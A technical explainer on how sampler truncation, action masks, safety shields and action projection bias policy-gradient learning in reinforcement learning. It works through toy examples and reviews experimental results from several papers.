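Response length adds another imbalance, which *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) analyzes. Suppose a group has one correct answer of 100 tokens with advantage +0.5 and one wrong answer of 300 tokens with advantage −0.5. The two advantages sum to zero, but if every token has equal weight in the loss, the average advantage per token is (50 − 150)/400 = −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so this average is often negative.

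Wang and colleagues prove that, to first order, when the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, the error lowers the policy's entropy if the advantage is a positive constant and raises it if the constant is negative. In the toy calculation, for example, a positive advantage moves the logits by a multiple of π′ − π, which shifts probability from the discarded tokens to the ones that were already likely.

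One experiment tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters that learned to solve math problems, sampling with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. When responses that exceeded the length limit counted as failures, the net advantage was negative and entropy rose by about 0.012 nats per step. When those responses were left out of the loss, the net advantage was positive and entropy fell by about 0.009 nats per step. Without top-k and top-p truncation, entropy stayed nearly flat under both treatments. It also stayed nearly flat when the sampler truncated and the trained policy was renormalized over the same tokens, so the cause was the mismatch between sampling and update, not the truncation itself.

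#### What fixes it

Weighting by importance ratios does not help, because every allowed token has the same ratio of unmasked to masked probability, Z, so the weighting only multiplies the extra term by Z. In these runs the allowed tokens held 99% of the probability on average, and Wang and colleagues found that 98% of the entropy effect remained with exact ratios. Taking four clipped PPO updates per batch made the effect seven times as large. Without truncation, the same four updates produced almost none of it.

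In longer runs, with over-length responses counted as failures, average accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% before training to 28.1% at step 25 and zero at step 50. Runs that renormalized the trained policy over the allowed tokens reached 69.2% by step 100. Choosing a baseline that made the net advantage exactly zero delayed the collapse by only 17 or 18 steps, because truncation removes more probability in failed responses and the errors at individual tokens still don't cancel.

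The collapse is sudden because a negative net advantage lowers Z, and a lower Z makes the next decrease larger. In a simplified model of top-k sampling, Wang and colleagues show that the discarded probability then reaches one half in finite time. A positive net advantage raises Z, which shrinks the error term, so its effect fades.

Uncorrected training also lowered accuracy on a 9-billion-parameter model. Ten more steps of it from a checkpoint at 78.7% reduced accuracy to 75.3%, while ten steps with renormalization raised it to 84.2%. The checkpoint came from 20 steps of uncorrected training, so part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage. In a third model, OLMo-3-7B, the effects went in the same directions, but entropy changed only about an eighth as much, so the size of the problem varies a lot between models.

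Marek and Ryabinin propose a more general correction, score centering, which subtracts from ∇log π its average under the sampler. For a mask, that average is ∇log Z, so the subtraction gives ∇log π′ and recovers correct masking. They didn't test the method on masks, only on samplers that differ from the trained model because of rounding, added noise or outdated weights. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) finds that the method can degrade when the sampler's weights are badly out of date. Storing the mask doesn't solve the problem of outdated weights either.

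A mask takes much less space to store than a full distribution, which Marek and Ryabinin put at about 608 kilobytes per token. For top-k sampling with k = 20, the mask can be stored as twenty token IDs. Instead of storing the mask, Wang and colleagues recomputed the allowed set from the trained network. Small numerical differences left the sampled token outside the recomputed set about 0.06% of the time, so they added it back to the set.

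In a survey of public training recipes, seven of the 55 that disclosed their sampler trained with an uncorrected mismatch between sampling and update. Truncation caused five of these mismatches, and temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, caused the other two. Several training frameworks did not add corrections until 2026.

Wang and colleagues did not test grammar masks, but the formula for the extra term applies to them too, and the error can be much larger. Top-p 0.95 never discards more than 5% of the probability, whereas a grammar can discard nearly all of it. Suppose a model gives an opening brace a probability of 0.05 and the grammar allows no other token. The true gradient at that token is zero because the brace is certain to be sampled, but the naive update still changes the brace's logit by 0.95 times the advantage. If the answer is wrong, the update makes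 the model less likely to write the brace, even though the grammar allowed nothing else.

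## What happens to the gradient when a shield replaces the chosen action?

The gradient stays correct if the program records the action the policy proposed and the reward that followed, but it becomes biased if the program records the shield's substitute as the policy's own choice. Masks avoid this problem because the sampled action is also the one executed.

### Four ways to record an override

A learning tuple records a state, an action, the next state and a reward for one step that the agent learns from. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four tuples for shielded agents. In all four, the next state is the one that followed the executed action. The last column shows each tuple when the policy proposes action c, the shield executes a instead, the reward is 1 and any override penalty is also 1.

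| Tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Record of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received | c, reward 1 |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | Received reward minus a penalty | c, reward 0 |
| Safe action | Executed | As received | a, reward 1 |
| Both | One record of each | Penalty on the proposed action only | c, reward 0; and a, reward 1 |

If the proposed action is safe, all four reduce to the same ordinary record. Despite its name, the naive tuple gives a correct gradient. It is unrelated to naive masking, which is a mistake.

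Of the 13 general-purpose replacement and projection methods for which Krasowski and colleagues list a tuple, six use the adaption penalty tuple, five the naive tuple and two the safe action tuple. In the original work on shielding, Alshiekh and colleagues described another option, which is to update both the executed action and the unsafe proposal with the same reward. They warn that an optimal policy can then propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

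### Recording the proposed action

With the naive tuple, the shield is effectively part of the environment. Let φ(s, x) be the action that the shield executes when the policy proposes x in state s. Proposing x then earns the reward r(s, φ(s, x)) and leads to the same next state as executing φ(s, x). If the shield picks its substitute at random, the reward and transition probabilities are averages over the possible substitutes. Krasowski and colleagues write out this modified MDP for any replacement rule, with discrete or continuous actions.

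The agent samples its proposals from π and the program updates log π of those same proposals, so the policy gradient theorem applies unchanged and gives the gradient of the return the agent earns with its shield on. The shield must not depend on the policy's parameters, for the same reason a mask must not. It also shouldn't have a memory the agent can't observe. If it did, the gradient would still be unbiased with complete sampled returns, but a critic that builds its estimates from its own values for later states would average over situations in which the shield acts differently.

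*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a convergence theorem for this construction. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which always executes a safe action and changes a proposed action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. Training has to start inside that set, and the filter, rewards and dynamics must not change over time. Under these conditions, any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP. The best policy it can find there, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy, because a perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and prevents all unsafe actions.

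Under the theorem, an algorithm keeps any convergence guarantee it already has, but PPO with a neural network has no general guarantee. The optimality result also fails for a conservative filter, which may block the best safe action.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy makes a single decision, choosing actions a, b and c with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Action a earns a reward of 1 and b earns 2. Action c is unsafe, and the shield always replaces it with a. The expected return with the shield on is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which also serves as the baseline.

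The gradients of log π in the table follow the same rule as in the first section's toy problem. The naive tuple uses the gradient for the proposed action, and the safe action tuple uses the gradient for the executed action.

| Proposed | Probability | Executed | Reward − 1.3 | ∇log π(proposed) | ∇log π(executed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | a | −0.3 | (0.8, −0.3, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.3, −0.5) |
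| b | 0.3 | b | 0.7 | (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5) | (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5) |
| c | 0.5 | a | −0.3 | (−0.2, −0.3, 0.5) | (0.8, −0.3, −0.5) |

Multiplying each gradient by its probability and its reward minus 1.3, then adding the rows, gives the average update to the three logits:

- naive tuple: (−0.06, 0.21, −0.15)
- safe action tuple: (−0.21, 0.21, 0)

The naive tuple's update equals the true gradient, found by differentiating the expected return directly. In both, each entry is the proposal's probability times (its return − 1.3), where 1.3 is the average return. Proposing c leads to a below-average return, so its logit falls. It falls 2.5 times as much as a's because the policy proposes c 2.5 times as often.

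With the safe action tuple, the program attributes the overrides entirely to a. It lowers a's logit by 0.21 instead of 0.06 and leaves c's logit unchanged. The probability of c still falls a little, because b's logit rises. After one step of size 1, it is 0.48, compared with 0.44 under the true gradient. The agent in this example still improves, but more slowly.

It also relies on an accurate critic. Changing the baseline doesn't change the average update with the naive tuple, but it does with the safe action tuple. There, c's entry is −0.5 × (1.3 − baseline), so a baseline of zero gives −0.65 and an overestimate of 2 gives +0.35. With the overestimate, the agent learns to propose the unsafe action more often, although it has never observed what that action does.

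In the same example, a penalty of 1 lowers the expected return to 0.8. With that as the baseline, the average update for the adaption penalty tuple is (0.04, 0.36, −0.40), which is a correct gradient for the penalized reward. The "both" tuple adds a second record for each override, and its average update is (0.12, 0.33, −0.45). This is not the policy gradient of either reward, because the additional push towards a comes from actions that the policy did not sample.

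A correct gradient may still make unsafe proposals more likely. If a earned 2 and b earned 1, the true gradient in the shielded environment would be (0.06, −0.21, 0.15). Proposing c would be as good as proposing a, since the shield replaces c with a, and the policy would learn to propose both more often. Alshiekh and colleagues warn about this outcome.

#### Using the executed action correctly

A program can record the executed action without bias if it also uses the probability of executing that action. In the example, the agent executes a with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Differentiating log(π(a) + π(c)) instead of log π(a) gives (−0.06, 0.21, −0.15) again. The mistake in the safe action tuple is therefore to pair the executed action with a probability other than that of executing it.

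To make this correction, the program must know every proposal that the shield would have turned into action *a*. That is easy with three actions and a fixed fallback, but it may take many safety checks when there are many actions. When the shield projects continuous actions, the executed actions have no ordinary probability density. For this case, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) instead prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that using the unprojected proposal's log-probability gives an unbiased gradient.

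### Why importance weights do not repair the mismatch

Learning from executed actions while updating π is a form of off-policy learning. The policy that produces the data, called the behavior policy, is different from the target policy that the program updates. Let μ(x|s) be the probability that the agent executes x in state s with the shield on. Importance sampling, described in the previous section, is the standard correction, and *Relative Importance Sampling for off-Policy Actor-Critic in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the weight for each sample as

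w(x|s) = π(x|s) / μ(x|s)

If the correction worked, the program would estimate the gradient for the policy running without its shield.

In the example, μ is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The weight is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for a and 0.3/0.3 = 1 for b. For c it is 0.5/0, which is undefined, but it would never be used because c never appears in the data. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists as a condition for importance sampling that the behavior policy give every action a non-zero chance. The shield violates this condition, as a mask does.

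With the baseline at 1.3, the weighted average update is (−0.09, 0.165, −0.075). If c caused a crash with a reward of −10, the gradient for the unshielded policy would be (1.04, 1.86, −2.90). If c instead earned +10, the gradient would be (−0.96, −1.14, 2.10). The shielded agent collects the same data in both cases, so no function of that data can produce both gradients.

An easy check is to average the importance weights. The average should be 1 under the behavior policy, but here it is 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. The missing 0.5 is the probability of c. Programs often divide the weights by their average to reduce variance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this method as biased but consistent, meaning that the bias disappears with enough data. That consistency requires coverage of every action. Here, dividing by 0.5 raises the average to 1, so the check no longer reveals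 the problem. It also gives a and b total weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which are the masked policy's probabilities, so the program's target is now the masked policy instead of the unshielded one.

A shield could restore coverage by letting some unsafe proposals through. If it passed one in a hundred, the agent would execute c with probability 0.005, and each such sample would have a weight of 100. The estimate would be unbiased, but half of its total weight would come from one step in 200. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that very large or small ratios can make gradients explode or vanish. The agent would also sometimes execute the unsafe actions that the shield is meant to prevent.

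In longer episodes, the shield changes which states the agent visits as well as what it does there, so an exact correction multiplies the ratios from all the steps so far. If the agent executed action *a* twenty times in a row, the weight would be about 10⁻¹¹. Using only the current step's ratio keeps the weights manageable but leaves a bias that more data does not remove, according to *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients* (2020).

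### Which record suits which algorithm

For PPO and other on-policy methods, the program should store the proposed action and its log-probability at the time of sampling. The ratio between new and old probabilities then starts at 1 and keeps its usual meaning. *BALLAST* (2026) follows this rule in a system that defends industrial plants by repeatedly changing their network configuration. When a sampled change would breach a safety or latency limit, a shield blocks it, and the program stores the sampled action with a penalty. When a separate check fails for reasons unrelated to the action, the program leaves that step out of the training data, since a penalty would only add noise to the gradient. By the end of training, the shield blocked about 10% of actions.

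Storing the executed action can go wrong in PPO in at least two ways. If the program also stores π of the executed action, the first ratio is 1, which looks correct, but the update has the same bias as the safe action tuple. If it stores the true probability of execution and later recomputes π, the first ratio for a in the example is the importance weight, 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. Because a has a negative advantage, clipping then removes its gradient, as it did for the mismatched mask in the previous section. The program therefore learns nothing from the 70% of its data in which a was executed.

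Krasowski and colleagues recommend the safe action tuple only with off-policy algorithms. In their PPO experiments with action replacement, it clearly impaired training.

Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can use the executed action because the Q-function, their estimate of an action's value, doesn't depend on whether the policy or the shield chose the action. The reward and next state followed from the executed action, so the record is accurate. For this reason, the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic on the executed action. This advice applies to critics that evaluate actions. PPO's usual critic evaluates only states, so it isn't affected by which action is recorded.

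The safe action tuple still leaves the Q-values of unsafe actions unlearned, because it provides no data on them. Suppose every estimate in the example starts at 5. The estimates for a and b fall to 1 and 2 as the agent tries them, while the estimate for c stays at 5. An agent that always proposes the action with the highest estimate will then propose c forever. The shield will execute a each time, so the agent will earn 1 when it could have earned 2 by proposing b.

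The designer can close this gap by searching only among safe actions. Gros and colleagues recommend this for Q-learning, both when the agent chooses an action and when the program computes the value of the next state. Training with the naive tuple also works, since it would lower the estimate for c to 1, the return that follows from proposing c. But a program should not learn from executed actions and then search over all proposals.

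An old record in a replay buffer can also become wrong if the shield changes during training. For example, the naive tuple "c, reward 1" becomes false once the shield starts replacing c with b. Engineers who expect to update the shield therefore have a good reason to prefer safe action tuples, which record the executed action and stay true because they describe only the environment.

### Building the shield into the policy

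In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) criticize a common way of combining shields with policy gradients, in which the policy keeps proposing actions until the shield accepts one. The accepted actions follow a shielded distribution π⁺, but the program updates log π as if they had come from π. Yang and colleagues point out that this is off-policy learning, and argue that it can converge to an optimal policy only if π⁺ gives some probability to every action that π might choose. A shield violates that condition by design, so the agent may end up with a suboptimal policy even if the shield has perfect information.

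Under their argument, learning can still succeed, but without a guarantee. Resampling until an action is safe gives the same distribution as a mask, so the update they criticize is the naive masking update from the previous section. With an exact baseline, its average is the true masked gradient. In the three-action example, resampling gives a and b probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and an expected return of 1.6, and the average naive update and the true masked gradient both equal (−0.24, 0.24, 0). The harm comes from critic errors and PPO's clipping, and its size has to be measured.

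#### The probabilistic shield

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to make the shield a layer of the policy and differentiate through it. Their shield also replaces the yes-or-no safety verdict with P(safe|s, x), the probability that action x is safe in state s. The shielded policy is

π⁺(x|s) = π(x|s) · P(safe|s, x) / P_π(safe|s)

where P_π(safe|s) is the average of P(safe|s, x) over the actions of the original policy. Actions that are safer than this average become more likely, and riskier ones become less likely. If every safety probability is 0 or 1, the formula is the ordinary action mask and P_π(safe|s) is the valid mass Z.

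Suppose a, b and c in the earlier example are safe with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.2. The original policy acts safely with probability 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.57. The shielded policy chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.35, 0.47 and 0.18 and acts safely with probability 0.81. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original when the same safety model is used to evaluate both.

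That model is a short program in ProbLog, a language that combines logical rules with probabilities. Neural networks supply the probabilities of basic facts, such as an obstacle ahead, and hand-written rules determine what follows from them. In one of the paper's examples, a car has an obstacle in front of it with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. ProbLog compiles the rules once into a circuit of differentiable operations, so the gradient can pass through it to the policy network.

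The learning method, probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), samples from π⁺ and updates log π⁺, which removes the mismatch. Since the safety estimates can be uncertain, an unsafe action with a high reward may still get through and become more likely. PLPG therefore adds a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe|s), with a weight α. The program should minimize this loss while it maximizes the return. (The paper's combined formula has the opposite sign on the safety term, which would make the policy less safe if a programmer copied it into a program that maximizes.)

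*ProSh* (2025) also sends gradients through a shield, but in TD3, an off-policy method for continuous actions. It stores every transition in a replay buffer and takes the shield into account when it updates the main actor.

#### The convergence claim

Yang and colleagues claim that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in every state. In that case the shield removes all unsafe actions, the safety loss is zero, and only the standard policy gradient for π⁺ remains. They then appeal to the policy gradient theorem.

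That theorem shows only that the gradient is correct. Training may still end in a poor local optimum, as it may with the masked policies of Chandak and colleagues. With perfect information, PLPG is the same as correct action masking. It adds something new when safety is uncertain, but the convergence claim doesn't apply in that case.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that the method, as described, evaluates only the next low-level action. Perfect sensors therefore don't guarantee perfect safety information. A car that is already going too fast may have no good next action, even if its sensors locate the grass exactly.

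#### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three environments with two configurations each. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, the agent has to stay off the grass. They compared PLPG with PPO without a shield and with VSRL, an earlier method that resamples actions until the shield accepts one. Every agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

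The table gives their results with perfect sensors. Each cell shows the normalized return over the last 100 episodes, followed by the normalized number of safety violations since the start of training. Higher returns and fewer violations are better. The last row averages the six rows above.

| Configuration | PPO | VSRL | PLPG without safety loss | PLPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.68 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.00 |
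| Stars 2 | 0.50 / 0.89 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.42 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.21 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.17 |
| Average | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.34 |

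On average, PLPG had 57% fewer violations than PPO and 41% fewer than VSRL. (The paper's text gives 50.2% and 25.7%, which don't match the relative reductions in its table.) With noisy sensors, which were more than 99% accurate, the reductions were 58% and 41%. A variant of VSRL that accepts any action with a small probability did better than plain VSRL, but PLPG still had 29% fewer violations.

The best evidence on the policy mismatch is the comparison between VSRL and PLPG without its safety loss. In Car Racing with perfect sensors, the safety rules give only zeros and ones, so both methods permit the same actions and differ mainly in which log-probability they update. Updating log π⁺ raised the return from 0.74 to 0.91 in one configuration and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the other, and reduced violations. The return was also higher in the remaining four configurations. The direction of the gain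 is therefore consistent, but its size is uncertain because there were only five seeds and the table gives no measure of spread.

The safety loss then lowered average violations from 0.44 to 0.34 and the average return from 0.73 to 0.64. Its weight, α, needs tuning. In the noisy environments, values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best, while α = 5 reduced the average return to 0.30 and raised violations to 0.60. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each configuration to minimize violations, which probably biases the results somewhat in PLPG's favor, although they tuned the VSRL variant in the same way.

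Only Stars 1 came close to the perfect safety information that the convergence claim assumes. In Car Racing, VSRL had more violations than unshielded PPO because its shield did not account for the car's speed or momentum. Looking further ahead can help. In Pacman, extending the safety check from one step to three cut PLPG's violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised its return from 0.81 to 0.86, but the circuit's size grew from 116 to 8,246 and one evaluation took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.01. At four steps, an evaluation took 27 seconds, and Yang and colleagues report no training results for that setting.

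## What does moving an unsafe continuous action to the nearest safe one do to learning?

Projection hides how unsafe a proposal was. Suppose an action is a single number u, such as a motor torque, and the safe set is u ≤ 1. The shield turns proposals of 1.5 and 3 into the same action, 1. Both lead to the same next state and the same return, so the learner can't learn that 1.5 was closer to safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this loss of information action aliasing.

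With several action dimensions, projection loses only part of the information about the proposed action. If a robot has two motors and only the first has a torque limit of 1, the proposals (1.5, 0.2) and (3, 0.2) both become (1, 0.2), but (3, 0.6) becomes (1, 0.6). In general, all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to a smooth boundary project to the point where the line meets the boundary. More information is lost at corners. If both motors have a limit of 1, every proposal with both torques above 1 becomes (1, 1).

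### Projection in the environment or in the policy

A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment. The learner then trains on the actions it proposed, as with the naive tuple in the previous section, and the algorithm needs no changes. Alternatively, the designer can make the projection the last layer of the policy. The policy's output is then already safe, and the update differentiates through the projection.

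Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same optimal values, assuming the safe set is convex, which guarantees a single nearest safe action. In both versions the network proposes an action, the projection makes it safe, and the environment responds, so the same network earns the same return. Projection also leaves safe actions unchanged, so it doesn't rule out any safe policy.

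The theorem doesn't guarantee that projecting a good policy gives a good safe policy. Gros and colleagues point out that the safe action nearest to the unconstrained optimum need not be the best safe action. Suppose two motors with thrusts u₁ and u₂ should together produce a thrust of 4, the reward is −(u₁ + u₂ − 4)², and the first motor is limited to 1. An agent trained without the limit may propose (2, 2). Projection changes this to (1, 2), which earns −1, although (1, 3) would earn 0. An agent trained with the projection can learn to propose (1, 3).

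Whether it learns this depends on the updates. Markgraf and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms rarely find an optimal policy in continuous problems, so knowing that the optima are equal offers little practical guidance.

### Stochastic policies

Most policy-gradient programs for continuous actions use a Gaussian policy, which draws proposals from a bell curve with a learned mean. As the previous section noted, projected actions have no ordinary probability density, but the program can still compute an unbiased gradient from the log-probability of the original proposal.

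To prove this, Gros and colleagues replace the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps actions slightly inside the boundary. Near any proposal, this approximation is one-to-one, so the density of the executed action is the density of the proposal times a factor for how much the approximation stretches or squeezes the space. For a given proposal, that factor doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. Letting the approximation approach the true projection gives the result.

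Markgraf and colleagues use this result to show that, for some algorithms, it makes no difference where the designer puts the projection. Their lemma covers stochastic policies with a critic that evaluates only states, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO. Both versions compute the advantage from the same rewards and state values, and both use the log-probability of the proposal. If they start from the same parameters, every update is therefore identical. Markgraf and colleagues do not analyze PPO, but the same reasoning seems to apply if the program stores proposals, because PPO's ratio also uses only their probabilities.

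An unbiased gradient can still be too small to learn from. For example, suppose the safe set is again u ≤ 1, the reward is −(u − 0.5)² for the executed action, and the policy is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. If the mean is 1.5, about 16% of proposals are safe, and the gradient with respect to the mean is −0.075. If the mean is 3, about one proposal in 32,000 is safe, and the gradient is −0.000025. Both gradients point towards the best action, but the second is about 3,000 times smaller. With a mean of 3, the learner would receive a long run of identical returns.

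#### Clipping

Clipping is the simplest projection. When each action component has its own upper and lower limit, setting every out-of-range component to its nearest limit gives the nearest permitted action. Programs that control simulated robots routinely clip actions this way, and usually compute the gradient as if they hadn't.

Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, showed that this usual estimate is unbiased but noisier than it needs to be. In the example with mean 1.5, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is −1.2 for a proposal of 1.2 and 6 for a proposal of 3. Both proposals execute as 1 and earn the same return, so the difference between their updates is noise. Fujita and Maeda instead differentiate the log of the total probability of exceeding the limit. This derivative is 0.58 for every proposal above 1, the average of the original derivatives over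 those proposals. Their method is the continuous version of differentiating log(π(a) + π(c)) in the previous section.

They compared the two estimators on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 seeds per task and one million steps per run. They measured the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final performance. The new estimator did significantly better on seven tasks with PPO and on four with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits the KL divergence of each update. (These counts come from the paper's results table; its text gives three and seven.) In longer runs on a simulated humanoid, the new estimator raised PPO's score from 3,107 to 3,650. In a simpler test problem, its advantage nearly disappeared with batches of 100 actions, because averaging over a large batch already removes much of the noise.

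The estimator doesn't recover the information that aliasing hides. Its average is the same as before, so when the mean is 3, the average is still −0.000025. It also requires the policy to sample each action component independently. For a more complicated safe set, the estimator would need the total probability of all proposals that project to the same point, which is usually hard to calculate.

Aliasing can also be useful. If the best action is full torque, a clipped Gaussian policy can choose it almost every time by moving its mean well past the limit. Fujita and Maeda note that a distribution confined to the permitted range has to become nearly deterministic to do the same.

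### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy outputs one action per state, with no random sampling. Algorithms such as TD3 train it with a critic q(s, u) that estimates the return from taking action u in state s. They compute the slope of q with respect to the action and change the policy's parameters to move the action in the direction that increases q. With projection, this slope can vanish in two ways.

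If the projection is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposed actions. In the example with reward −(u − 0.5)², every proposal above 1 is worth −0.25, so an accurate critic is flat there and provides no gradient to move a policy that proposes 3 back toward the safe range.

If the projection is part of the policy, the critic takes only safe actions as input and isn't flat. At u = 1 its slope is −1, which correctly points towards 0.5. But the chain rule multiplies this slope by the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal. That derivative is zero for proposals above 1, so the policy's gradient there is again zero.

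With several dimensions, the derivative of the projection is a matrix, the Jacobian. Gros and colleagues show that, for a safe set with flat sides, this matrix keeps the part of the slope that runs along the boundary and deletes the part perpendicular to it. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-deficient because it maps some non-zero changes to zero. For the two motors with a limit on the first, the Jacobian is

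M = [0 0; 0 1]

so the second motor can still learn while the first can't. At a corner, M can be zero, and neither motor learns.

Gros and colleagues recommend including M in the calculation because leaving it out generally biases the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, the biased gradient would help, because its slope of −1 would move the proposal back from 3. But in a network that shares weights between states, that update could also change the action in other states without any gain in this state.

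Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing does more harm when the projection is in the policy, because the projection's Jacobian loses rank however good the critic is. When the projection is outside the policy, the critic is completely flat across aliased actions only if it is accurate. A neural network's errors usually leave some slope, which may point in a useful direction but can also mislead. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, warn that actor-critic methods can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter has corrected their consequences.

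### Ways to restore the signal

When the projection is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, w‖u − u_safe‖². In the example, this adds a slope of −4w at a proposal of 3 and −w at 1.5, so the push back toward the safe set grows with distance. A fixed penalty for every override would leave the critic just as flat beyond the boundary.

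A reward penalty doesn't repair the Jacobian when the projection is in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues test two remedies for this case:

- The per-sample loss adds the squared distance directly to the policy's loss. It considers only the current step and stops pushing once the proposal reaches the boundary.
- The penalty critic, which Markgraf and colleagues introduce, is a second critic that takes the proposal as input and predicts the discounted sum of all future penalties. The policy follows the ordinary critic through the projection and also moves downhill on the penalty critic.

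In the illustrations, the per-sample loss moves the policy to the boundary of the safe set, while the penalty critic moves it into the interior. The penalty critic can move it further partly because a safe action near the boundary may still lead to more overrides later.

Other methods avoid differentiating through the projection. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) identifies vanishing gradients as a general problem of projection layers. It avoids the problem by using the critic's gradient to find a better safe action, then training the policy to output that action. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) explains that this works because the update never uses the projection's derivative. *FlowPG* (2024) replaces the projection layer with a normalizing flow, a learned invertible map, and notes that vanishing gradients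 can be especially harmful early in training.

Gadipudi and colleagues train only on executed actions. They use implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates the critic on actions missing from the data, and the policy learns to imitate the executed actions with the highest advantages. Aliased proposals therefore never enter the value estimates. The data still lack near-collision states because the filter prevents the agents from reaching them, so Gadipudi and colleagues create such states artificially and train the policy on the filter's outputs in those states.

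### The experiments

Markgraf and colleagues compared the approaches on four tasks. In the first two, the agent must stabilise a pendulum and a quadrotor, respectively. In the third, a point robot must reach a goal with at least one obstacle in its way. In the fourth, the agent controls a battery and a heat pump to keep a building at the right temperature at low cost.

They used TD3 for deterministic policies and A2C for stochastic ones, with seven training runs per setting and ten test seeds per run. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows TD3's average test return, with the best weight in brackets. Returns closer to zero are better.

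| Task | In environment | In environment, with penalty | In policy | In policy, per-sample loss | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |

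Without remedies, TD3 did worse with the projection in the policy than with it in the environment on every task except the pendulum, and several of the runs with it in the policy failed to converge. The per-sample loss and the penalty critic both fixed the convergence problems. In the paper's statistical tests, at least one of them matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task.

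The proportional penalty had mixed effects on TD3. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut the average number of overrides from 194 to 46 and improved the return. In the energy task, weights of 1 and 2 eliminated overrides, but the return fell to −23.1 and −20.9. On the pendulum, every weight lowered the return, down to −45.5 at a weight of 2, even though the unpenalised policy had hardly any overrides.

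The best remedy depended on whether safety and performance were aligned. In the stabilisation tasks, the best action often lies well inside the safe set, which favors the penalty critic. In the navigation task, the shortest safe path runs close to an obstacle, so the best action lies on the boundary of that set and the per-sample loss is enough.

For A2C, the two unmodified versions gave identical results, as the lemma implies, so the next table has one column for both. With A2C, adding a penalty is also equivalent to adding a penalty critic.

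| Task | No remedy | Penalty | Per-sample loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 (0.5) | −7.1 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 (1) | −58.6 (0.5) |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 (0.1) | −24.8 (0.1) |
| Energy | −14.1 | −13.4 (2) | – |

(The energy task has no entry for the per-sample loss because the paper's A2C figures there repeat its TD3 figures exactly, which looks like a copying error.)

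The pendulum result shows how much aliasing can harm learning even when the gradient is unbiased. Unmodified A2C needed 170 overrides on average and had a return of −177.1. A penalty weight of 0.5 almost eliminated the overrides, but a weight of 2 brought the return back down to −156.4.

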